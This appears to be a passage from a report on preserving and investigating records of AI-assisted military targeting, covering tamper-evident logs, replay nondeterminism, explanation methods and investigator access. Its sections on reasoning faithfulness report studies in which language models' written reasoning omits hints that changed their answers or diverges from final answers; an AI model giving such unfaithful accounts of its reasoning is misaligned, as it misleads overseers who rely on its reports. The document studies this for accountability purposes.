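Bindschaedler and colleagues post their fingerprints on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single organisation controls. They estimated the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 entries on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They accept that a simpler service may be better when the parties already agree on whom to trust. A force and its inspectorate can agree on this in advance, but a bereaved family abroad had no part in that agreement and may trust neither of them, so public posting has an advantage for the family. It would also expose a force that kept one version of a log for its own lawyers and another for the court, because both versions could be valid chains but only one would match the posted fingerprint.

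### False entries and missing ones

A chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If Analyst A types "launchers visible" without looking at the picture, the chain will preserve her sentence. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records what AI agents do and seals each record with a digital signature. It acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. An intruder who takes over the recording computer can also write false entries from then on, but the chain still protects earlier entries as long as a copy or a fingerprint of them is out of the intruder's reach.

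A checker also cannot detect an event that was never logged. If an analyst telephones the commander instead of using the platform, the call leaves no gap in the chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) offers a partial remedy for decisions that do pass through software, which is to withhold each approval until its record is safely stored. In a targeting system, the order to release a bomb would be blocked until its log entry was stored.

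Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric takes the opposite approach. Recording must never delay or stop the software it monitors, so when storage fills up, the system drops or summarises entries under a stated policy. This rule suits a battery firing at an incoming rocket, where a broken logging server could cost lives, but not the attack on the baker's building, where the commander had days and could have waited for the server. A force could block planned attacks while logging is down but let urgent defensive fire go ahead, and number the log entries so that an investigator can see how many are missing.

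His own tests show that a log can be protected against undetected tampering and still be far from complete. NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering that he tried and recorded every expected call to a model. But its average completeness was only 65% when measured against everything the test scenarios required it to record, because it does not yet capture some kinds of event.

### What the chain costs

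Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of about 48 microseconds and a size of 512 bytes per log entry, on an ordinary computer with mostly simulated events. *AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence layer for AI-assisted work, recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. That was 93 times slower than adding the same events to a plain list, but far faster than any person or model produces them. At the US campaign against Iran's pace of about 340 targets a day, 100 entries per target would need under two seconds of computing and 17 megabytes of storage a day.

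Collecting the records from many places is harder. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili sent records from 314 machines in ten regions to a central service, the service lost none of them, but it never accepted more than about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took around 27 seconds or longer. A force that locks approvals until the record is safe should therefore count a copy on a local server as safe and forward it to the central service afterwards.

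How log entries are structured matters to an investigator, as well as how many there are. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a simulated log for the moment when a safety rule had evaluated an action. A plain-text search returned 79 matches, one of them relevant. The same search on labelled fields returned only the relevant entry.

### How much storage ten years requires

The decision log is small, and video takes up most of the storage. A force that keeps 20 aircraft in the air all day, each recording at 5 megabits a second, would produce about 1.1 terabytes of video a day.

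- One aircraft, one hour: 5 ÷ 8 × 3,600 = 2,250 megabytes, or 2.25 GB.
- Twenty aircraft, one day: 2.25 × 24 × 20 = 1,080 GB, or about 1.1 TB.
- Ten years: 1.08 × 3,650 = about 3,900 TB, or 3.9 PB.

| What the force keeps | Assumption | One day | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All video | As above | 1.1 TB | 3.9 PB |
| Video linked to strikes | 10 strikes a day, 10 hours of footage each | 225 GB | 0.8 PB |
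| Every version of a large model | One 100 GB version a week | 14 GB | 52 TB |
| Decision log | 1,000 nominations a day, 100 entries each, 512 bytes per entry | 51 MB | 0.19 TB |

The log would fit on a laptop. Even if notes and pictures made each entry a hundred times larger, ten years of entries would take up only 19 TB, so storage cost does not justify deleting the log or the models.

The video would fill about 200 hard drives of 20 TB, or 400 with a second copy. A sharper picture at 25 megabits a second would need five times as many. A rich air force could afford that, but many would rather delete some footage. Keeping only footage linked to strikes would save four-fifths of the space but lose evidence that nobody recognised as relevant. In the warehouse case, an aircraft on another task might have filmed the displaced family moving in next door a week before the attack. A compromise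 would be to keep everything for two years and only strike footage after that, which would need about 1.4 PB over ten years.

Ten years may also be too short. The flight log that was decisive in *Benzer* surfaced 18 years after the bombing, and the judgment on the Chora compound came after 15. Makers of medical devices in the European Union must keep technical documents for at least ten years, or 15 for implants. The decision log is small enough that a force could reasonably keep it for much longer.

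### What should stop deletion

A deletion hold is an order that suspends routine deletion for particular records. No judgment discussed here lists the events that should trigger one, but the duty to take every reasonable step to secure evidence suggests several:

- a report of civilian harm from anyone, before staff have decided whether it is credible;
- a death or serious injury in custody;
- a request from an investigator, a court or an ally;
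- a correction to the database entry behind a strike, for instance when someone relabels a "workshop" as a home;
- the discovery of a fault in a model or its settings, in which case the hold should cover every strike that relied on them.

If the hold starts only after staff find a complaint credible, they may already have deleted the footage that would have proved it. An automatic trigger avoids this. The correction of a database entry is an especially useful trigger because it doesn't depend on a family knowing whom to write to.

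A hold on deletion must cover the strike file, the video, the model version, the database as it stood that day, and the files of other strikes with the same fault. Staff also need an index of where all of this is stored, which the Dutch defence ministry lacked for the Hawija footage. The unit under investigation must be unable to lift the hold, or it could delete records, as somebody deleted data from the British special forces' server. Some storage systems prevent anyone from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. Only an official outside the chain of command should be able to release a hold, and the log should record who did so and why.

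Keeping everything for ever would harm people too, because a checkpoint records the faces and movements of thousands of travellers whom nobody suspects. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries, and adds another entry recording the erasure. The chain can still be verified, because its fingerprints don't depend on the erased contents. A force could use this method for travellers it never stopped. But after the erasure an investigator can establish only that a decision happened and what it was, so a hold must block erasure for anyone the force detained or attacked.

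### Why a replay may give a different answer

Replay means running the preserved model again on the preserved inputs to see whether it gives the same output. It can fail for four reasons, even if nobody has tampered with anything.

The model may have changed since it produced the output. Engineers replace versions, and companies that offer models over the internet retire them at a few months' notice or alter them without changing the name.

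If the software looked up a building in a database, a replay today will find today's entry, which may have changed. In NovaFabric's default replay mode, the software uses stored answers in place of the model's but still contacts live tools and databases, and only two of ten test workloads that used tools ran to completion. A force that replays a targeting system has another reason to disconnect it from live systems, because some of the system's tools send orders.

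A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, and it normally picks each one at random, favoring the more probable ones. An investigator can repeat the picks if the force saved the settings and the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. An operator can also set the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token.

That should make the output identical every time, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000 and 4, gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. It adds another 4 and again stores 1,000. If it first adds 4 and 4, and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, do billions of such additions, in an order that depends partly on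 how many requests they are handling together.

#### The Feynman experiment

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traced most of the variation to this cause. The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

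The researchers showed that a language model can answer the same question differently because the batch of requests varies. A server groups whatever requests arrive together, so the number of other users changes the order of the additions and sometimes the answer. Repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives the same result every time, so the common earlier explanation, that the chip's many parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order, was largely wrong for language models. An investigator who saved the model, the question and the seed could still get a different text, because nobody recorded how busy the server was.

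The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

#### What later tests found

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that making output repeatable could slow a shared server. With 11 requests running, output fell 56%, from 931 tokens a second to about 415, when one request needed repeatable answers. The paper's alternative lets the server generate text at full speed, re-checks recent text in fixed-size blocks, and goes back to the last matching token if something differs. More than half of the requests in its tests never had to go back. A force could therefore require repeatable output only for questions about targets.

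The test closest to an analyst's work comes from medical regulation. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked models whether official documents showed that a device met a requirement. The models answered "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quoted their evidence. Suzuki sent 70 identical requests to 14 commercial services, five times on each of two days. Twelve of the services changed at least one verdict. For one request, one model answered both "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" on the same day, citing different studies in the same document.

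The quoted evidence changed more often than the verdict. One service's verdict changed on 11 of the 70 requests, but its cited passages changed on 23. This matters for target files because two runs might both identify a building as a workshop but point the analyst to different photographs. Another service's verdicts were stable all day, but some changed the next day while the model's name stayed the same, so a one-day test would have missed the change.

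Suzuki also built a system on his own computers with every stage fixed, from reading the scanned page to writing the verdict. It reproduced 776 assessments exactly after interruptions, in a different order, on another machine and on a later day. Fixing the batch effect added 18% to the running time. But when he moved the system to a different model of graphics processor, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed. A second machine with the new model reproduced those results 11 days later, so the difference came from the type of chip, not chance. He recommends archiving the model, its drivers and its software environment with the records. Nobody outside his company has repeated the work, and he didn't measure whether the verdicts were right.

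Image classifiers are usually much smaller than language models, and a force can run them on its own machines with a fixed batch size, so their outputs should be easier to reproduce exactly. The outputs of language models, such as the ones used in Maven, are harder to reproduce unless the force controls the server.

### Exact and statistical replay

An exact replay reproduces the logged output character for character. In the baker's case, if version 4.2 again outputs "military workshop", 0.68 for the preserved image from May 2023, the investigator has good evidence that the log records the correct model, settings and image.

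She can then change one thing and see how the output changes. If she gives the classifier the newer image, from May 2026, and it labels the building "commercial", using that image would probably have kept the building off the list. Because the replay is exact, the change of image must have caused the change of label. Suzuki fingerprinted the result of every stage so that he could find the first stage at which two runs differed.

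An exact replay doesn't prove that the output was correct, that Analyst A saw it, or that the software produced it at the logged time. A forger who still has version 4.2 can run it on a more convincing picture and write the result into the log, and that entry will replay exactly. Investigators can detect the forgery because the altered log won't match the outside fingerprint, which was made before the forgery.

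When an exact replay is impossible, an investigator can do a statistical replay by running the model many times and counting the answers. Suppose the log records that a language model was given 12 intelligence reports and that its answer to an analyst was that they supported military use of the building. In 1,000 replays, the model gives that answer 700 times and answers that the evidence is inconclusive 300 times. The logged answer is therefore plausible, but the replays also show that the analyst could easily have received the other one. The force could have discovered this beforehand by running the model more than once, which bears on whether it took feasible precautions.

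If none of the 1,000 replays gives the logged answer, the model's true frequency of giving it is probably below 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Either the log entry is false or the replay differs from the original run in some way that nobody recorded, and the investigator can't tell which from the replay alone. If eight of the 1,000 replays gave the logged answer, the entry could be genuine despite being rare, like the eight answers that gave "New York City" as the birthplace.

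At 95% confidence, five identical answers in a row show only that the chance of a different answer on each run is below about 45%. To show that the chance is below 1%, an investigator needs about 300 identical answers.

Suzuki considers statistical agreement too weak a check on a recorded judgement about one case, because it describes what a model tends to do. That objection is fair if the question is what appeared on the analyst's screen on 7 June, so the force should always store the output itself and use replay to test the stored copy. The statistical result is more useful for judging whether the force should have relied on the model at all.

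#### Which step made the difference

Targeting software may work in several steps, such as finding reports, summarising them and ranking the building. An investigator will want to know which step caused the nomination. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that re-running one step to test its importance can mislead if all the later steps make fresh random choices. In the paper's imaginary chain of four steps, one step decides most of the outcome and two have no influence. Under this test, a step with no influence can appear exactly as important as the decisive one, because the later steps' fresh choices change the result.

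The remedy is to repeat the later steps with their original random draws, so that only the step under test changes. The useless steps then have no effect. But in about one run in ten, the decisive step also appeared to have no effect, because it affected the result in two ways that cancelled out. The log should therefore contain the random draws of every step, and an investigator shouldn't rule out a step because one replay found no effect.

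### When the record is lost with the weapon

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, destroying the drone's computer. Jamming or distance may also cut a drone off from its base, and its crew may keep it from transmitting because a signal would reveal its position.

The amount of evidence lost depends on when the target was chosen. If software nominated the building and a commander approved it, the record is on a server at headquarters and only data from the last seconds of flight is missing. If the munition selected its own target after launch, the explosion destroys the record of the selection, including the image, the label and the score.

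A drone or munition could send some of that record home. Ten entries a second at 512 bytes each need about 41 kilobits a second, less than 1% of the video stream above. The last image before impact would add little, since it is a single still picture. The logging design for smart devices in *Accountability of Things* (2023) uses less bandwidth, sending a trusted party only one fingerprint per entry. This works for a drone that comes back, since staff can check its log against the fingerprints it sent in flight. It is nearly useless for a munition that explodes, because nobody can recover a picture from its fingerprint.

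If an enemy may capture the drone, the recorder can sign each stretch of the log with a new key and destroy the old one. Whoever takes the drone then gets only the current key and can't forge entries from earlier stretches. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a fast system that has this property and also prevents an attacker from cutting off the end of the log unnoticed.

A drone out of contact can still keep a chained log, but nobody outside it can confirm the log until the drone returns. Under the format in *PALA-1 Audit Records*, a checker reports separately the part of the log that an outside witness has confirmed, so a court could give that part more weight without throwing out the rest. Partial records should be handled the same way. NovaFabric accepts a record from one machine even when the record from the machine that started it never arrives, and marks the gap, because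 the records that survive a crash are the ones an investigator most needs.

If a munition cannot transmit data and will not survive the attack, the force knows before launch that the munition's record will be lost. A court would probably not treat data that burned in an explosion like the bullet fragments mislaid in *Jaloud*, but the state can prepare for a loss it foresees. Before launch, staff can record the model version, the target types and area they allowed, the time limit, the latest images of the area, and why they accepted a weapon that would leave no record. Another aircraft may be able to film the attack.

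Investigators can also run an archived copy of the munition's model on pictures of the site from other cameras. If the model labels the baker's van a rocket launcher in 400 of 1,000 pictures, they have strong evidence that the weapon was unsafe to use there and that a test before launch would have shown this. They still can't say that the model made this mistake on the night of the strike, because the picture it acted on no longer exists.

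## What a model's explanation of its own output can prove

When the picture survives, an investigator can rerun the model on it and get the same label, but that doesn't show what in the picture produced the label. Explanation methods try to identify this, but they address only the first of three questions about the decision to attack: why the model gave its output, what the software displayed to the operator, and why the commander acted.

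In the strike on the baker's building, the classifier probably chose "military workshop" because the old image it used showed two launchers. A method that highlighted the launchers would explain the label correctly, but it would not reveal that the screen showed the image's date only in a side menu, or what Commander C believed when he approved the attack.

### Before or after the strike

The reasonable commander test, which the court applied in *Chora*, is limited to the information available at the time. No court has yet said so, but it follows that an explanation generated after the strike is not evidence of what the commander knew. If engineers produce a heatmap of the launchers on 20 June, Commander C did not have it on 8 June, so it can't be used by the state as his reason for the strike or by the family as a warning he ignored.

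A later explanation can still be evidence of other things. If it shows that a model reacted to irrigation pipes, the force has a fault to fix and other strikes to review. If the force's software could have produced the explanation in two seconds, the investigator can ask why nobody did so before the attack. Engineers who saw similar heatmaps during testing may also have had reason to know of the fault, even if the commander did not.

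An explanation that the software displayed and logged before the approval was part of the information available to the commander, even if it was wrong. If the screen displayed a claim that three independent reports supported a target nomination, when all three came from one informant, that false claim might help show that the commander acted reasonably. The investigator would then examine the role of the people who designed and approved the display.

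A log of what was displayed doesn't prove that the commander relied on it. The Australian Army Research Centre monitored participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and its findings suggest that people may not always give weight to the data a decision-support tool offers them. The log should therefore show whether the reviewer opened the explanation. The software should also timestamp each explanation when it generates it. Otherwise, a new explanation in a file that staff assemble months later could be mistaken for one the commander had seen.

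### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number showing how much it raised or lowered the output. With images, the software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap. One simple method covers part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* describes a submarine display that uses heatmaps for an ambiguous fishing boat. The heatmaps show the operator that the harpoon raised the "military" score, so the operator can discount it. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this.

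| What the model can see | Score for "military" |
|---|---|
| Neither hull nor harpoon | 0.10 |
| Hull only | 0.20 |
| Harpoon only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Covering the harpoon lowers the score by 0.50, from 0.70 to 0.20, and covering the hull lowers it by 0.30. These drops add up to 0.80, but the whole boat raised the score by only 0.60. The totals differ because the hull and harpoon reinforce each other, and the method counts that effect twice.

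SHAP, another common method, avoids this by adding the features in every possible order and averaging the results. The harpoon adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its share is 0.40. The hull's share is 0.20, and the two shares add up to 0.60. Both calculations are correct, but they give the harpoon different numbers, so a log that records "harpoon: 0.50" without naming the method is hard to interpret.

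Attribution shows which part of the input influenced the model's output, but not which feature of that part the model responded to. If an attribution map highlights the cylinders on a lorry, the model may be detecting rockets, or it may be reacting to any long objects on a lorry. The white paper also warns that decision-support systems often combine neural networks with rules, and that explaining each layer is not enough without explaining how the layers work together.

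### Counterfactual tests

In a counterfactual test, the investigator changes one input and checks whether the output changes. For example, the investigator could replay the classifier with the newer image of the baker's building. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the investigator has to run each version of the input many times.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, examined a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, made about a few lines of code that generate random numbers. The code could return any whole number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that the names of the two settings in the code, "max" and "min", caused the mistake because they suggest a range. When they renamed the settings "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made the mistake in only one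 of 30 attempts.

An investigator could test a targeting system by changing its input and replaying the decision. Suppose a model judged in 700 of 1,000 replays that 12 intelligence reports supported military use of a building, and one report called the place "the former launcher workshop". If replacing that phrase with "the building" cuts the count to 90, the old name was responsible for most of the result. Staff should then recheck other buildings with old military names.

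Karvonen and colleagues also examined whether tools that translate a model's internal activity into words help an AI agent predict the results of such tests. They gave the agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to judge whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three such tools. None of the tools improved the predictions, although similar tools had helped researchers find quirks that others had deliberately trained into models. One likely reason is that the tools seldom connect cause and effect. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

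Reading a model's internal activity is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the model and testing it. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost about one or two dollars. The tests have limits, since an edit can change several things at once and some outputs shift after trivial changes in wording. The researchers found the written explanations from their investigations often compelling but probably incomplete, and treated only the measured results as fact.

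### Source citations

Some systems list source documents with an answer. The list may come from a software log of the documents retrieved and passed to the model, which records what the software did. Or the model may write the list as part of its answer, in which case the list is generated text and may be wrong. An investigator needs to know which kind of list the user saw.

Citations are useful to an analyst because they lead to evidence outside the model. "Launchers in yard: satellite image, 4 May 2023" would have shown Analyst A the image's date, which she never looked at. But a citation does not prove that the document determined the answer. In Suzuki's repeated tests, the cited passages changed more often than the verdicts did, so the cited passage may not be the one that affected the verdict. An investigator can test whether a document affected the verdict by replaying the model without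 it.

A model's answer can also depart from a source in its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the written reasoning of three leading models in tests with sources it calls "opposing". In 65.1% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then did not follow it in its answer. The figure was 96.7% on safety and social topics. Someone who read only the reasoning might find it responsible. In a target file, the rejected source could be a resident's message that the launchers had gone, so the record should include every document that reached the model, even if the answer did not cite it.

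### A language model's written reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are also model output, though they look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether the steps mention what influenced the answer.

In the usual test, experimenters give the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 Anthropic study, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

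Young extended the test to 12 openly available models, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on the model's size.

These figures don't show that reasoning became more faithful after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of a mention. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a second method raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" is therefore of little use to an investigator who doesn't have the details of the test.

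The reasoning mentioned the hint in 79.4% of cases when it came from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a false statement that the model had chosen the same option before. Targeting software may be influenced in a similar way, because a database can include the system's own earlier label for a building. An investigator who suspects that an old label affected the output should replay the model without it, since the reasoning may not mention the label.

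If a model's reasoning does not mention an influence, that influence is less likely, but an investigator cannot rule it out. By the same figures, the hint changed the answer in about 29 of every 100 runs that included one. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 20 of those 29 runs and left it out in nine. If it never mentioned the hint in the other 71 runs, 80 runs would contain no mention, and the hint would have changed the answer in nine of them, or 11%.

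Young also roughly compared the reasoning with the final answers by counting keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An operator who sees only the final answer may miss a doubt expressed in the reasoning. The force should log both texts and record which was on the screen.

Researchers have also studied whether answers depend on the written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning to see whether the rest of the text followed them, and reports that the role of the reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how far answers depended on steps other than those that logically supported them. Models were less certain when this dependence was greater, with correlations between 0.33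 and 0.80, but the study found no consistent link between the dependence and whether the answer was correct. An answer's reliance on the steps that logically support it is therefore poor evidence that a nomination was right.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation could be faithful to the model and still not help its reader. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI model advised them after assessing each car's photographs and specifications, and its advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations, and some saw the separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications.

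Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy improved because people more often followed an adviser that was usually right.

The separate assessments reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. When the two assessments agreed, the share fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Both assessments came from the same model, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. A targeting screen that shows "image: workshop" next to "phone data: workshop" could have the same effect if one model produced both labels.

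The gain also depends on how often the adviser is right. The separate assessments raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.9 percentage points but lowered rejection of wrong advice by 6.1 points. If those changes stayed the same with a worse adviser, the display would reduce overall accuracy when less than about 55% of the advice was correct (6.1 ÷ (4.9 + 6.1)).

Other experiments are more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports two randomised experiments, one with factory workers inspecting electronic products and one with radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays. Participants who saw a heatmap along with the AI's score performed better than those who saw only the score. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants said they noticed errors when an explanation did not match the evidence.

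These results are compatible, because explanations seem to help people who can check them against the evidence and have the skill to do so. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and see whether there is a lesion, whereas the car buyers learned mostly about the AI's reasoning and little about the car. If so, explanations would help an analyst looking at a lorry in a clear photograph more than one judging from phone data whether a stranger is a fighter.

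The most relevant military study is *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The study used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found no automation bias. Shereshevsky, a co-author, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information eliminated the difference.

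The study is evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply defer to machines, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. Participants in an experiment may also take more care than analysts working through a long list. Explanations made people as willing to trust software as a human officer, but that doesn't show that they approved the right strikes. If approvals rose after a force added explanations, an investigator would need to know whether the analysts also rejected more of the wrong nominations.

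### When several models and tools contribute

A nomination may pass through several models and tools, so an explanation of the last one can miss the step that mattered. Mahale's method for tracing that step reruns one step while keeping the same random draws in the later steps. It also separates a step's direct effect from its effect through later steps.

His invented chain can be applied to the baker's building. Suppose a retrieval step picks one of two images with equal probability, the old one with launchers (1) or the new one with a bakery (0). A ranking step gives the same value as the image nine times out of ten and the opposite value otherwise. The final score is the average of the two values. In the logged run, the software retrieved the old image, the ranking step also gave 1, and the final score was 1.

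- Rerun retrieval and let the ranking respond. The average score falls to 0.5, so the total effect of retrieval is 0.5.
- Rerun retrieval but hold the ranking at 1. The average score is 0.75, so the direct effect is 0.25. The other 0.25 passed through the ranking.
- Rerun only the ranking. The average score is 0.95, an effect of 0.05.

An investigator who tested only the ranking step would conclude that it made little difference and might miss the retrieval step, which chose the old image. Mahale compared two rules for identifying the responsible step. The first selects the last step that could still have changed the outcome, which was ranking in all 60 simulated runs. The second selects the step with the largest effect, which was retrieval in 52 of them. Both rules are defensible, so a report should state which one it used.

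One step can also affect the output in opposite directions. An intercepted call might raise a building's score and also prompt a later check for civilians that lowers it. Percentages of responsibility then become meaningless. In one of Mahale's examples, the total effect is 0.30 but the part that passes through later steps is 0.40, or 133% of the total. Investigators should report each effect with its direction.

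Some steps are unsafe to rerun, so Mahale recommends recording whether each tool only reads data or changes something in the world. He has tested the method only on invented chains and has not run his planned experiment on a working system. The method also cannot be applied to the people using the system, since nobody can rerun the morning of 7 June with a different image on Analyst A's screen.

### Should forces use systems they cannot explain?

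The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that commanders who can't explain why an AI system reached its conclusion may be unable to meet military doctrine's standards of justification and accountability. Just Security similarly argues that a weapon whose design or use prevents a state from investigating harm makes it harder to hold people responsible. If these arguments are right, forces should not use a system whose outputs nobody can explain. How much a commander must understand is unsettled, however, and *Through a Glass, Darkly* notes the lack of clear guidelines.

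The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood disagrees. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that explanations mainly help engineers who design systems or look for faults, while users need to be able to predict what the systems will do. He compares the systems to animals in combat roles, which soldiers can work with if they know how the animals will behave. He also warns that explanations could make users underestimate the chance of mistakes, and the car-price experiment lends this some support. On this view, thorough testing and good human judgement are enough.

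Testing records answer some of an investigator's questions better than a model's explanations do. They can show how often a classifier was wrong and on what kinds of image, and so whether the force should have used it. The reasonable commander test applies to the commander's own reasons. But neither the testing records nor the commander's reasons can show why the software nominated a particular building, or which other nominations have the same fault. An investigator who asks those questions is looking for faults, and Wood accepts that explanations are useful for that.

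Wood also assumes that the people who develop and use these systems are trying to act in good faith. That assumption is reasonable for designing them, but an investigator can't rely on it. If the only account of a strike is the reason a commander wrote down after the hospital reported the deaths, the investigator needs something to check it against.

A ban on unexplainable systems would have a different weakness, because it would depend on what counts as an explanation. A language model can always produce an explanation, but Young's results show that the explanation may leave out what changed the answer. A loosely worded ban could allow the language model and exclude an image classifier with years of good test results. Nor would a ban have prevented the attack on the baker's building, since the label had a simple and correct explanation.

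A narrower rule would serve investigators better. A force should use a system to propose targets only if the force can preserve the model and rerun it with changed inputs, and the reviewer can open the underlying evidence and give a reason for the attack that does not depend on the model's output. An opaque classifier could meet these conditions, but a model that its supplier changes without notice and does not archive could not, even if its explanations were clear. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft has called for mandatory disclosure of algorithms in reviews after a strike, but disclosure would be of limited use if the version used for the strike no longer existed.

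The rule is harder to apply to a munition that selects its own target. In a later article, Wood (2026) argues that people can remain responsible for such weapons through the limits they set before launch, and compares this to setting a thermostat. If the room is too cold for a sick visitor, the person who set the temperature is responsible, although the thermostat had no information about the visitor. Critics reply that people must be able to supervise the weapon while it operates.

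Wood's argument helps an investigator establish who was responsible for the limits. But nobody reviewed the particular target, so there is no human reason for attacking the baker's van instead of another vehicle. Only the model's output could explain that choice, and if the record burned with the munition, investigators have no explanation to test. The case for refusing to use an opaque system is therefore stronger for these weapons than for software that advises an analyst.

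## Who may see the records: investigators, allies, suppliers, courts and families

A force could keep every record described so far and still fail in its duty to investigate if the unit that carried out a strike decides who may read the records. The head of the targeting cell lowered the model's threshold eight days before the strike on the baker's building. If an investigator has to ask that officer for an extract from the log, the officer can leave out the change.

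### Investigators who can search for themselves

Independent technical access means that investigators can search the records themselves, on a copy that the unit under investigation does not run. Asking the unit's staff is a poor substitute. If an investigator asks whether anyone verified the baker's building, the staff can truthfully answer that Analyst A reviewed an image on 7 June. An investigator who can search the records will also find the 2026 image that nobody opened, and can list every other nomination based on an image as old as the one Analyst A reviewed. In *Benzer*, prosecutors could only ask, and the air force's flight log stayed hidden.

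German prosecutors fared better after the Kunduz air strike. According to Rešlová's extracts, the Federal Prosecutor General, who was outside the military chain of command, asked the armed forces' operations command for all its findings in November 2009 and received a large number of reports three days later. He still depended on what the command forwarded, but he could check it against American aircraft recordings. An AI-assisted strike may leave thousands of log entries in several systems, and an outside investigator may not know which ones to request.

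The Dutch inquiry into the 2015 bombing of Hawija had trouble getting records even though its members were independent. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, could not read secret papers until the spring of 2021, when its members had security clearance and a secure room. Ministry staff had to search scattered systems by hand. Some interviewees gave the commission documents that the ministry had not supplied. The military intelligence service refused one request because it thought it had already answered the commission's questions, but the commission disagreed.

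The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija also wanted the F-16 footage from the morning after the attack. After a year and a half of requests, the ministry replied in November 2022 that the footage did not exist, because it had been of no further use and new recordings had replaced it the next day. Staff found it in March 2025, during a wider search connected with a lawsuit. In a letter to the minister, the commission objected to the withholding of a crucial source.

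A second commission, under Harm Brouwer, found no sign that anyone had hidden the footage on purpose. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence, it blamed several factors, including misunderstandings, staff changes and confusion over terms. The first commission had fragments of the footage in a video compilation supplied by the ministry, but nobody recognised them. These mistakes obstructed the inquiry as much as concealment would have. If every recording had carried the number of its strike, investigators with their own access could have found the footage whatever the staff called it.

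The Dutch commander suspected civilian deaths and told headquarters, but he left this out of the report that went to prosecutors because he had seen no hard evidence. The commission concluded that prosecutors would have opened an investigation immediately if he had included it. Prosecutors should therefore receive the underlying record of a strike, or at least have access to it, as well as the unit's summary.

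Investigators also need legal powers. Sorgdrager's commission relied on voluntary interviews, and some witnesses no longer remembered important moments. It recommended that the next inquiry be able to question soldiers under oath. The Dutch Ministry of Defence replied that this was possible only in a criminal investigation or before a body with that power, such as parliament. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates disasters and accidents, has that power but may not examine events in armed conflict.

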